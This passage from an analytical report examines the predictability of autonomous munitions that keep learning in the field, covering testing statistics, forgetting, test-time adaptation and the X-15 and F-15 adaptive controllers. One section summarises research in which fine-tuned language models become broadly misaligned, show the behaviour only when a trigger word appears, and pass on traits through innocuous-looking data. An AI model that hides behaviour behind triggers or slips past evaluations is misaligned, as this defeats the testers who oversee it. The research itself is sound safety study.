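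Because the properties are separate, learning can reduce one without reducing another. An overnight update puts a munition's technical predictability in doubt, but engineers can restore much of it by rerunning the tests before take-off. Operational predictability on the next flight need not decline much, since the parameters stay fixed until the munition lands. The operators' understanding may decline the most, even if the new version passes every test, because nobody has told them what has changed.

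Learning after activation damages technical predictability, operational predictability and understanding at once, and an operator who gets no report of the updates cannot tell that their understanding is out of date. An armed force that dealt with only one of these problems could easily believe it had dealt with all of them. For example, it might require the software to pass an automatic test after each update in flight. That would protect technical predictability up to a point, but the operator would know no more about the updates than before.

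### How the terms match those of the ICRC and SIPRI

Only UNIDIR uses the labels "technical" and "operational" predictability. The ICRC distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, which concerns the process, from predictability in a broad sense, which concerns the outcome. SIPRI's researchers use no matching pair of labels, and the closest ideas in their work come from three studies, one written jointly with the ICRC.

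| UNIDIR's term | Closest idea at the ICRC | Closest idea at SIPRI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often a system fails, although the wording also rules out "unintended effects" | Blanchard and Bruun: functioning as intended for a given time in a given environment | Closely |
| Technical predictability | Part of predictability in the narrow sense | Boulanin and Verbruggen: the need to evaluate a system again whenever it learns | Loosely, because someone can know a process without knowing how well it will perform |
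| Operational predictability | Partly the narrow sense, partly the broad one | Boulanin and colleagues: whether the user knows whom or what the weapon will attack, where and when | Loosely, because UNIDIR's term covers every action on a mission, including those before an attack |
| Predictability of effects | Predictability in the broad sense | Boulanin and colleagues: "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects | Closely |
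| Understandability | Part of the narrow sense, and the idea of a "black box" | Boulanin and colleagues: opaque software as a cause of "cognitive distancing" | Loosely, because UNIDIR's term varies with the person |

The terms match least closely in the rows that matter most for a learning weapon. The ICRC's narrow sense covers both whether the munition still performs as tested and whether anyone understands how it works, but an overnight update can change one without the other. If a diplomat asks for "predictable" weapons in this sense, a manufacturer might answer with new test results, and both could be satisfied without realizing that they meant different properties.

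In the UNIDIR study, Holland Michel separates a system's actions from their effects. This distinction helps little with a munition that destroys itself when it strikes, because its most important action and the effect are practically the same event. It is more useful for a drone that searches, waits, turns back and searches again, since most of its actions harm nobody.

### Measuring how much is enough

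*UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* lists Holland Michel's five recommendations. Governments and experts should agree on common terms for predictability and understandability. They should look at what people outside the military are doing about both, and study what determines the appropriate level of each. They should also develop standard metrics for grading them. The last recommendation is to assess whether training and testing can give people a robust understanding of AI and allow for its unpredictability.

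The demand for standard metrics can be reconciled with another UNIDIR finding. Spazian and colleagues write that predictability and understandability are "not static or universally measurable qualities", but a common scale can still have different required levels in different settings. Inspectors everywhere measure noise in decibels, although the limit is lower beside a hospital at night than at an airport. Similarly, one could grade munitions on a common scale and require more predictability over a port than over a closed area of sea.

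Understandability is harder to measure on a scale, because a score would apply only to one person and one version of the software. An examiner could show an operator recordings of 50 situations, ask whether the munition would attack in each, and count the correct answers. If an update then changed what the munition did in ten of those situations, an operator who had known the old version perfectly would score 40, even if the munition now performed better in all ten. An armed force that allowed updates every night would have to test its operators every morning or accept that their scores were slightly out of date.

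If the threshold is less than one failure in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a munition meets it. Testing each of the fifty-odd versions that our munition goes through on a long flight would take more than 150,000 trials. That is impossible with real flights, but more feasible if each trial consists of playing a stored recording to the classifier, which a computer can do very quickly, perhaps even on board. However, the calculation assumes that the recordings resemble what the munition will meet, which nobody can guarantee in a war.

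In its 2020 press release, UNIDIR said it was unclear how to measure and enforce thresholds. UNIDIR (2021) held an online event for delegates to the CCW talks, with Holland Michel and the roboticist Aude Billard as speakers. The programme still included the questions of what "sufficient" predictability would be and how to measure it. Spazian and colleagues call the development of such metrics an open technical challenge, and report that existing test methods are poorly suited to finding an autonomous system's weaknesses or estimating how likely each one is to matter.

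### Failures that come from the data

Holland Michel's next report, *Known Unknowns*, explains why tests and battlefields differ. According to UNIDIR's summary (2021), an autonomous system performs as desired only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used to develop and test it. In war, smoke, damage, weather and enemies all interfere with collecting such data. Autonomous systems will therefore fail at some point in ways nobody can predict, and these failures are the "known unknowns" of the title. Holland Michel said that all complex weapons fail, but that the ways autonomous ones fail are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

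Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an early account of the report, gives the example of a 2020 video in which an executive of a military sensor company showed off software that could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets.

The same article contrasts errors that testing reveals with errors that it misses. If tests show that a camera mistakes trees for people, soldiers can watch for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people, and this never happened in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until the attack is over. The camera's error resembles the fault in munition A, and the infrared sensor's error belongs with munition B. Holland Michel argues that every autonomous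 weapon has some faults that testing misses, so his argument would apply to the radar munition even if its engineers had frozen its learning.

*Known Unknowns* identifies the gap between development data and battlefield data as one of the main problems. A munition that trained on battlefield signals would narrow that gap, which is a serious argument for learning after fielding. However, nobody labels the signals a munition picks up in flight the way engineers labelled the original recordings, so it can train on its own mistaken classifications as if they were correct.

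Bad data, like an enemy's decoys, can mislead learning software long after the software receives them. Software trained on foggy pictures may keep making mistakes in clear weather. Engineers reviewing the flight would find nothing wrong with the pictures taken at the moment of the strike, because the software had learned the error an hour or a week earlier. To trace it, they would need a record of every update and the data behind it.

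UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) distinguishes safety risks, which come from the inherent limits of AI systems, from security risks, which come from deliberate attacks. Data collected in a war can pose both kinds of risk, and a learning munition's records alone might not show whether a misleading signal was an accident or a decoy.

Unforeseeable failures also make it harder to assign responsibility. Spazian and colleagues note that it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a specific fault that no test or review gave them reason to expect. But autonomous systems are well known to fail, and this general knowledge might itself be a reason to anticipate harm. The problem is more acute for a learning weapon, because the people who chose to let it learn also chose to let its test results go out of date. They could hardly argue that the tests had shown no such fault if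 the tests had examined different software. Spazian and colleagues accept part of this when they write that the findings of a weapon's legal review may need regular revision if its machine-learning elements change over time.

UNIDIR discussed some of these problems with 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries in a series of exercises between September 2020 and June 2021. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports on the discussions, in which participants decided how much autonomy to allow at each step of four fictional attacks. Military experts said that armed forces have no incentive to deploy a weapon they do not understand, or one whose unpredictable behaviour they cannot limit. This is somewhat reassuring about munition B, whose failures would alarm any buyer, but less so about a learning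 munition whose failure rate keeps falling, because such a weapon could look successful for a long time. Some participants thought that reckless actors might put fragile AI into critical roles as soon as they could. The exercises left some technical questions open, including how to manage human control over systems that learn continuously.

UNIDIR's recent publications often deal with military AI in general. For instance, Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) reflects on regional consultations about the responsible use of military AI. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) again attributes unpredictable and potentially harmful outcomes to poor, scarce or biased data. A weapon that trains on its own sensor data is more exposed to this problem than one with a frozen model, because engineers can at least examine the frozen model's training data before release.

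## What further training does to a tested neural network

Suppose engineers give the frozen radar munition 300 trials, each with a different signal from the kind of coast where an armed force expects to use it, and it classifies every signal correctly. They still can't conclude that it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is about one in five million if the munition fails 5% of the time, and about three in four if it fails 0.1% of the time, so the engineers can rule out the first rate but not the second. By convention, they reject any failure rate that would produce no failures in the trials less than 5% of the time. After *n* trials without a failure, the highest rate they can't reject is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, which is about 1% for 300 trials.

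Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet was no deadlier, its makers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the makers would surely want to change the software in that time.

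They could not carry on counting if they did. The formula contains a single *p*, so it works only if the failure rate stays the same during the trials and afterwards. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes an unchanging system and an unchanging pattern of use. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, define such a pattern narrowly, for example as dry daytime driving in a city, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. They also warn that successive decisions by the same car are often linked, so treating them as independent trials is at best an approximation. For the same reason, fifty signals from one radar on one afternoon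 are worth far fewer than fifty independent trials.

If the munition updates itself once an hour on a nine-hour flight, it uses nine versions of its classifier, and testing each of them to this standard takes about 2,700 trials in total. To be 95% confident that all nine meet the standard, the engineers need around 4,650 trials, because each extra version is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. A ship's air-defence system that stayed on for thirty days would go through 720 versions, and testing each one before the next update would require a trial every twelve seconds. A computer replaying recordings could work that fast. But if it reused the same 300 recordings every hour and kept only the updates that passed, it would gradually favour versions that happened to do well on those recordings.

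Engineers could instead treat the learning program as part of the weapon under test. They would run 300 complete simulated missions with learning switched on, and count a mission as a failure if the munition attacked anything it should not have. If there were no failures, the failure rate per mission would be at most about 1%, however many versions the munition used during the missions. This is probably the best statistical case for a weapon that learns. But it requires 300 missions, whereas the test of the frozen munition required 300 signals, and those missions must fairly represent everything the munition might learn from, including whatever the enemy transmits to mislead it. If the munition also keeps what it has learned from one mission to the next, each trial has to cover its whole service life.

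### Reusing results from an earlier version

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that such systems are safe, requires claims about reliability to be supported by tests of the same software version. Discarding every old result after each update seems wasteful, since a new version usually has a lot in common with the last one. But the guide describes reusing data from earlier versions of machine-learning components as probably infeasible, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed inside them.

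*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for carrying over some evidence to a new version of a self-driving car, or to the same car in new surroundings. The assessor needs some prior knowledge of how the old and new failure rates are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through a case in which a car moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because hazardous situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. On those assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Collecting more winter evidence soon stops helping, because it doesn't resolve the assessor's doubt about how the seasons compare.

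The car's software is the same in both seasons, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. An assessor of the learning munition would need a reason to believe that each new version was no worse than the tested one. Weather statistics provide a similar reason for the car, but the munition's assessor would have to rely on knowledge of what further training does to a network.

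### How an update for one signal affects others

A very small classifier shows why an update meant to change the response to one signal usually also changes the response to others. Suppose it takes two measurements of a signal, each between 0 and 1, for how short the pulses are and how closely they follow one another. It multiplies each measurement by its own parameter, both 0.6, and adds the results. The harbour radar measures 1 and 0.5, so its score is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.90, which is below the threshold of 0.95. The munition then picks up an unfamiliar signal that measures 1 and 0, and its software updates the classifier to raise that signal's score from 0.60 to 0.66. Because the second measurement is 0, only the parameter for short pulses can raise the score, so it goes up to 0.66. The harbour radar also has short pulses, so its score rises to 0.96, above the threshold, although the munition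 has not yet come near it.

Let *g*(*x*) be the list of rates at which the score of signal *x* changes as each parameter changes. A small update that raises the score of signal *a* changes the score of signal *b* by about η *g*(*a*)·*g*(*b*), where η is the step size and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The update therefore also raises *b*'s score if both scores depend on the same parameters in the same way, and lowers it if they depend on them in opposite ways.

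In the small classifier the slopes are the measurements, so anyone can see which signals' scores will change together. In a neural network with millions of parameters, the slopes also depend on the parameters, so they change with every update. Two signals that look different to an engineer may have slopes that overlap heavily. The engineer can calculate this overlap for any two signals on file, but not for a radar that nobody has recorded.

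This sharing is also why neural networks are useful. A network that learned each signal separately would be a library of stored signals, and could not recognise a radar whose signal differed slightly from them.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

The same sharing leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys a network's performance on old material. A munition that trained for a week over a coast where the enemy used only one new type of radar might get better at recognising that type and worse at recognising older ones. The engineers' test results for the older types would then be wrong, even though those radars had not changed.

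Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024) studied a different problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and classified 200 new ones. It got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a much simpler linear model, or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder.

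In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by trial and error on a floor with constant friction, so it had nothing new to adapt to. Its walking improved for about three million training steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed at every attempt. Continued training can therefore make a system worse even when its environment does not change.

Dohare and colleagues found that many of the networks' internal units had gone dormant. They largely fixed the problem with an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which occasionally gives one of the least-used units new random parameters. A standard technique that keeps the parameters small also worked well in many cases, and one network that used it was still improving after 5,000 tasks. The loss is therefore not inherent in neural networks. The randomness makes prediction slightly harder, however. Resetting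 a little-used unit hardly changes the network's immediate behavior, but it affects what the network learns later, so two munitions that received identical signals could come to behave differently unless engineers had fixed the random numbers beforehand. Work on forecasting the loss is more recent and includes *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026).

Loss of plasticity hardly matters for a munition that destroys itself after nine hours, since Dohare and colleagues report that it may not occur over a small number of tasks. It could matter for a ship's air-defence system that learned for years. Neither weapon would have the advantage of the image networks in their study, which were given a correct label for every training image.

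### Narrow training with broad effects

Engineers can check for forgetting by retesting what the network could do before, but it is harder to check for changes in behaviour that seems unrelated to the training material. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, first reported in February 2025. The researchers trained GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It never did so before the extra training. The more capable GPT-4.1 gave such answers about 50% of the time after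 the extra training.

Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for it, for example for a security class. Checking only the answers in the training data would not have distinguished the harmful data from the harmless, because the code was identical in the two insecure datasets.

A test could also miss the change. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request. They also found more bad answers when questions were formatted like the training examples, so a tester who used ordinary prose would have underestimated the problem.

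Other researchers have repeated the finding with different material. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports led to bad answers up to 40% of the time, in models from several companies. The leading explanation is that the same thing happens as in the two-parameter classifier, but on a larger scale. Some internal features of a language model seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training that strengthens these features to produce one kind also makes the others more likely. One group found that training on insecure code strengthened a feature associated with a "toxic persona", which then became active on unrelated questions. Suppressing such features considerably reduces the effect, as does further training on a small number of harmless examples.

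Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add some support for this explanation. They compared the model's internal activity before and after the narrow training, and found that it had shifted in overlapping directions for the training prompts and the test questions. They could also use the model's activity on a question before the training to partly predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. If such predictions became reliable, engineers could estimate an update's side effects before installing it.

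Screening the training data may not help much. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had the resulting model generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model also became misaligned, although a person inspecting the numbers would have seen nothing wrong with them.

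The results of Betley and colleagues matter for a radar munition mainly as a warning about testing. Engineers might check that an update had improved the munition's response to the new radar, and that it still recognised the old ones, but never think to check the behaviour that had changed. The results do not suggest that a radar classifier might turn malicious, because it has no views on anything and the effect they found was nearly absent in weaker language models. They would apply more directly to a weapon that used a large language model to interpret orders or describe what its cameras saw.

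### A changing model and a frozen one in a changing world

However, a frozen model also gets worse as the enemy buys new radars, the seasons change, and dust collects on the sensors. Freezing the tested software cannot preserve the performance that engineers measured. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a targeting model that trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. It also warns that repeatedly tuning a model for one setting can harm its performance in others that its original training covered. Neither point is based on measurements of a weapon, but both fit what researchers have found with image classifiers. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that let such classifiers keep learning in use, notes that a frozen classifier cannot recover from a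 change its makers did not anticipate, while one that adapts can forget its original training and compound its errors.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) compared a frozen image classifier with others that kept adapting, without labels, during use. Each classified a stream of 7.5 million photographs with two kinds of distortion, one fading in as the other faded out, as when fog turns to rain. Tent, a common adaptation technique, adjusts the network's parameters to make it more confident in whatever it has just predicted, right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of images that some of the classifiers got right, along with results from an older benchmark a tenth as long.

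| Classifier | Older, shorter benchmark | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium | Long stream, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA: learns only from confident and varied predictions | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA: the same, but keeps parameters close to their original values | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb: learns much as ETA does, but returns to the original parameters every 1,000 steps | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

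Six of the seven existing methods that accumulated changes eventually did worse than the frozen classifier. The most troubling case is ETA. On the shorter benchmark it was right more than twice as often as the frozen classifier and showed no sign of trouble, so anyone who stopped testing there would have approved it. On the long medium stream, however, it was almost always wrong. EATA, the exception, also fell behind a frozen classifier when Press and colleagues tried it on a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

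For predictability, the spread between runs matters as much as the average. At each level of difficulty, Press and colleagues did nine runs with different orders and speeds of distortion. On the easy runs, the frozen classifier's accuracy varied by about 0.2 percentage points either way. One of the adapting methods, SLR, averaged 22% accuracy and varied by about 18 points. Users could not have predicted SLR's accuracy from the difficulty of the images alone, because it also depended on what the classifier had seen before.

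Press and colleagues could keep the difficulty constant only because they had first measured a frozen network on thousands of images under each combination of distortions. An armed force could similarly measure how a frozen munition's accuracy falls in rain or among unfamiliar transmitters, and not use it in conditions where it does badly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes much the same point as the comparison of munitions A and B, using six imaginary self-driving systems that perform equally well on average but differ in how easily their failures can be predicted from fog or bends in the road. A frozen model's decline is therefore easier to manage than the averages suggest, provided somebody notices that conditions have changed, which may not happen in a war.

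Newer methods have made adaptation much better. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested many of them on the same kind of long stream, at three levels of difficulty. The frozen classifier's accuracy was 33.9%, 16.9% and 1.3%, from easiest to hardest. Two of the newer methods stayed below 3% at every level. The best, which used the paper's own reset method, reached 51.4%, 42.8% and 22.2%. Adaptation of this kind clearly beats freezing on average, but it still misclassifies almost four in five of the hardest images.

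Their method deals with model collapse, a failure in which a network assigns every image to a few categories. A program monitors how concentrated the predictions are. When the concentration rises above its running average, the program restores the original parameters in the layers closest to the network's output, and in more layers if the collapse is worse. With a vision transformer on the hardest stream, these resets raised the accuracy of one adapting method from 14% to 28% and cut the variation between runs from about 8 points to less than 1. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, also timed resets by monitoring the predictions, and gained two to three points over resets at fixed intervals.

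These classifiers are the closest published parallel to the learning munition, since they too sort degraded sensor data into categories with nobody correcting them. The comparison has limits. At one signal per second, a munition would take about 87 days to receive 7.5 million signals, so a nine-hour flight may be too short for collapse, though a ship's system could receive that many in a single deployment. But Lim and colleagues suspect that collapse comes sooner with fewer categories, and the radar classifier has only four, compared with 109 in their smallest benchmark. Nobody in these experiments was trying to mislead the software. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although missing an air-defence radar and attacking a civilian one are very different failures. Salako and Muhammad show that failure records which do not separate false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic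 conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

Resets are a simple form of bounded learning, or learning within limits that people fix in advance. If the munition that attacked the harbour radar had returned to its tested parameters every hour, and had not received another misleading signal since the last reset, the radar would have scored 0.90 again and the munition would have flown past. A reset triggered by signs of collapse would probably not have prevented the attack, because one misjudged radar does not make the predictions bunch together. But the hourly reset would also have erased anything useful the munition had learned about the enemy's new radars, which was the reason for letting it learn.

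## Aircraft that adapt in flight: the X-15, the F-15 and the X-62A

Between resets, a learning munition's actions depend on what it has already detected as well as on the signal it is receiving. This lowers its operational predictability, which is how well people can anticipate its individual actions on a mission. It also causes munitions launched with identical software to start behaving differently from one another.

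A learning model changes its list of parameters, *w*, after each signal. After the signal *x*ₜ, the parameters become *w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + *u*(*x*ₜ, *w*ₜ), where *u* is the update. Each update starts from the parameters produced by the previous one.

Even in a simple example, the same two signals can have different effects depending on their order. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.5, moves halfway towards 1 when the munition detects a military radar, and moves halfway towards 0 when it detects a ferry. If the munition detects the radar first, the parameter goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If it detects the ferry first, the parameter goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. If the parameter were instead the plain average of everything detected so far, it would end at 0.5 in both cases. History is therefore a lasting problem only if the learning rule does not settle on the same values whatever the order. Engineers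 can test whether a real system settles, and NASA did so in flight.

### What the X-15 adjusted

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air. This change in air density is difficult for a control system to handle, because a small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply in thick air but has almost no effect near the top of the climb.

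The third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted three numbers called gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. A gain sets how far the control surface moves for a given error in the aircraft's rotation. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the MH-96 kept each gain as high as it could without making the control loop unstable, much as a sound engineer turns up a microphone until it is about to howl. A filter picked out small oscillations at the frequency where instability would begin. A motor raised the gain when these oscillations were weaker than a reference level and lowered it when they were stronger. The gain could not go outside a fixed range.

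The X-15's adaptive control system, the MH-96, used about the simplest form of adaptation, and it mostly worked. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) records two persistent failures that affected performance in 65 flights. Pilots preferred the MH-96 to the conventional system for flights out of the atmosphere. On the simulator, the MH-96 kept the aircraft flyable after engineers altered the aerodynamics so much that nobody could have flown it unaided.

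But the gain often differed from its theoretical value. Turbulence, electrical noise, structural vibration and the pilot's stick movements all contained some of the frequencies that the filter let through, so they lowered the gain even though the loop was stable. A large, slow signal saturated the electronics and hid the real oscillation, so the gain rose too high. The gain at a given height and speed therefore depended partly on what had happened in the preceding seconds.

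The gain also determined whether the small rockets that turned the X-15 in thin air were armed. To save fuel, the MH-96 armed them automatically when the average gain reached the 90% level and disarmed them when it fell to 60%. At 75%, the rockets might be armed or disarmed, depending on which threshold the gain had crossed last, so a pilot who knew only the height, speed and gain could not have worked out whether they were armed.

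### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the third X-15 on a mission planned to reach 250,000 feet. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began arcing a minute after release and put electrical noise into the aircraft's systems for nearly three minutes.

The noise kept pushing the gains down and slowed their recovery. Thompson and Welsh point out that this would hardly have mattered in the atmosphere, where the X-15 handled acceptably even at minimum gain. Near the top of the climb, however, low gain made the MH-96 keep the rockets disarmed except for brief periods. Adams had no indication of this in the cockpit. By bad luck, the rockets had just rearmed each time he was due to manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded as he expected.

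Just after the peak, Adams switched to a second stick that fired the rockets directly. He apparently misread his attitude display and turned the nose further from the direction of flight, until the aircraft was flying sideways and went into a spin. His large commands and the fast rotation then masked the oscillations that would normally have reduced the three gains, so all three rose to their maximum.

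The spin stopped at about 120,000 feet. As the aircraft fell into thicker air, it needed a lower pitch gain, but the gain stayed too high. The tail surfaces began swinging back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams lost effective control of both. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the X-15 started to break up, and Adams was killed.

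The MH-96 was only one of many causes. Barshi and colleagues blame managers for not requiring tests of the experimental equipment. They also blame ground control and the design of the aircraft, because neither alerted Adams to the trouble. A controller told him he was "looking real good" 15 seconds after he had reported losing two of his dampers. His main instrument had two display modes, and he seems to have responded to one as if it were the other. He was also supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks, but he left it engaged. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. Thompson and Welsh add that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have made the oscillation impossible. Even so, they conclude that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", since in theory it should have worked despite such practical compromises. The system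 worked as designed, but its designers had not considered this combination of conditions.

Parts of this failure had appeared before. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll after a saturated signal had let the gain climb too high. But nobody had considered the arcing motor, the disarmed rockets, the misread display and the spin together.

The accident shows the risk of relying only on parameter limits. The aircraft could be destroyed without any gain leaving its permitted range, because the maximum gain was suitable at 250,000 feet but much too high at lower altitudes. A fixed limit on the parameter therefore did not set a fixed limit on the aircraft's behaviour. The same could happen with a munition whose parameters may change by at most 5%, for example, if a 3% change were enough to put a harbour radar above the threshold.

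*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes Flight 3-65 as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Few such vehicles have flown, so this record offers only limited reassurance. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) reproduces the circumstances behind the controller's behaviour with a detailed computer model. The behaviour was therefore not random, and someone could in principle have foreseen it if they had thought to simulate that particular sequence of events.

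### A neural network that learned in the F-15

Nearly forty years later, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight. The aim was to help a pilot keep control after damage that nobody had planned for. The network worked alongside a conventional controller:

1. The pilot moves the stick, and a reference model calculates how an ideal aircraft would rotate in response.
2. The conventional controller calculates the surface movements that should produce this rotation, using a simplified model of the undamaged aircraft.
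3. Sensors measure the actual rotation. The difference from the ideal is the error.
4. The network adds a correction to the commands. The correction is a sum of inputs, such as the pilot's commands and the angle of attack, each multiplied by its own weight.
5. A learning rule adjusts the weights 80 times a second to shrink the error.

In each time step Δ*t*, the rule changes a weight *w* by −*G*(*eb* + *L*|*e*|*w*)Δ*t*, where *e* is the error, *b* is the input that the weight multiplies, *G* sets the speed of learning, and *L* sets how strongly the rule pulls the weight back towards zero. The version NASA tested in 2006 had 23 weights (seven for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw), far fewer than a radar classifier would have.

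The engineers restricted the learning mainly by giving each weight an upper and a lower limit and by adding "dead zones", which stopped a weight from changing while the error was small. To set the dead zones, they simulated moderately aggressive flying in an undamaged aircraft and made each zone 20% larger than the errors they saw.

One of the simulated failures made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, the small wings near the front, responded to the angle of attack. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports the phase margin, which is roughly how much extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. With a mild failure, the margin was about 47 degrees whether or not the network was learning. With the most severe failure flown both with and without learning, it was 17 degrees without learning and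 46 degrees with it.

However, the weights did not always settle, especially after the larger failures. In one test, the pilot repeated a frequency sweep, a series of ever faster stick movements, without resetting the network. The weights kept changing, and one of them hit its limit. The aircraft followed the ideal response more closely, but its margin against instability at high frequencies had shrunk, and Bosworth warns that further learning in that direction could eventually have set the structure vibrating. The learning rule used only the error, which had fallen, and had no measurement of stability.

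Pilots do not normally fly frequency sweeps, so this was a harsh test. But Bosworth notes that gusts, a sudden swerve to avoid a collision or abrupt manoeuvring after a failure might affect the weights similarly. A pilot would especially want to know how the aircraft will respond in those situations.

### One failure, two pilots

The other simulated failure jammed the left half of the horizontal tail. Pulling the stick then produced only half the expected pitching, along with a strong unwanted roll. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The table shows their ratings for fine tracking, as reported in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007). With learning on, Pilot B rated pitch and roll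 separately.

| Position of the jammed surface | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees from neutral | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees from neutral | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Pilot A found the aircraft as good as before or slightly better. Pilot B twice got into a roll oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses kept reinforcing each other. Without learning, the three versions of the failure should have felt almost the same in this kind of flying.

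The ratings are few and subjective, and the pilots were learning too, as Pilot A's improvement without the network shows. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found firmer evidence that the network had changed in different ways when they put the weights recorded at the end of each flight task into a mathematical model of the aircraft. Only the weights from Pilot B's two bad runs produced an abnormal roll response. The same aircraft with the same learning rule had come to handle differently depending on who had been flying it and how.

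They traced most of the trouble to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch correction. In the model, setting this weight to zero made the roll response look more normal. Increasing a different weight in the roll network also fixed the problem, with no apparent drawback. The learning rule never made that change because the errors during the oscillation were too small to leave the dead zone, which was meant to stop the network from learning too much.

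In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain another cause of the oscillations. One of the network's inputs came from the conventional controller's response to the same error that drove the learning. The two signals usually had the same sign, so the corresponding weight tended to grow in only one direction. A delay of about a twentieth of a second between the computers worsened the problem. The growing weight caused oscillations, which increased the error, which made the weight grow faster. The munition that trains on its own mistaken classifications would be in a similar loop.

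All this happened in a system with a mathematical proof that the error and the weights would stay within bounds. The proof did not show where within those bounds the weights would end up, or whether a pilot could comfortably fly the aircraft with them.

For the next version, the engineers changed the network's inputs, slowed the learning, made the weights decay and gave each axis a single dead zone. Burken and colleagues report that with jammed control surfaces, the new version performed significantly better than both the earlier network and the controller without learning. The engineers could therefore fix the defects, but they had needed test flights with skilled pilots to find them.

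### Learning on the ground, flying in the air

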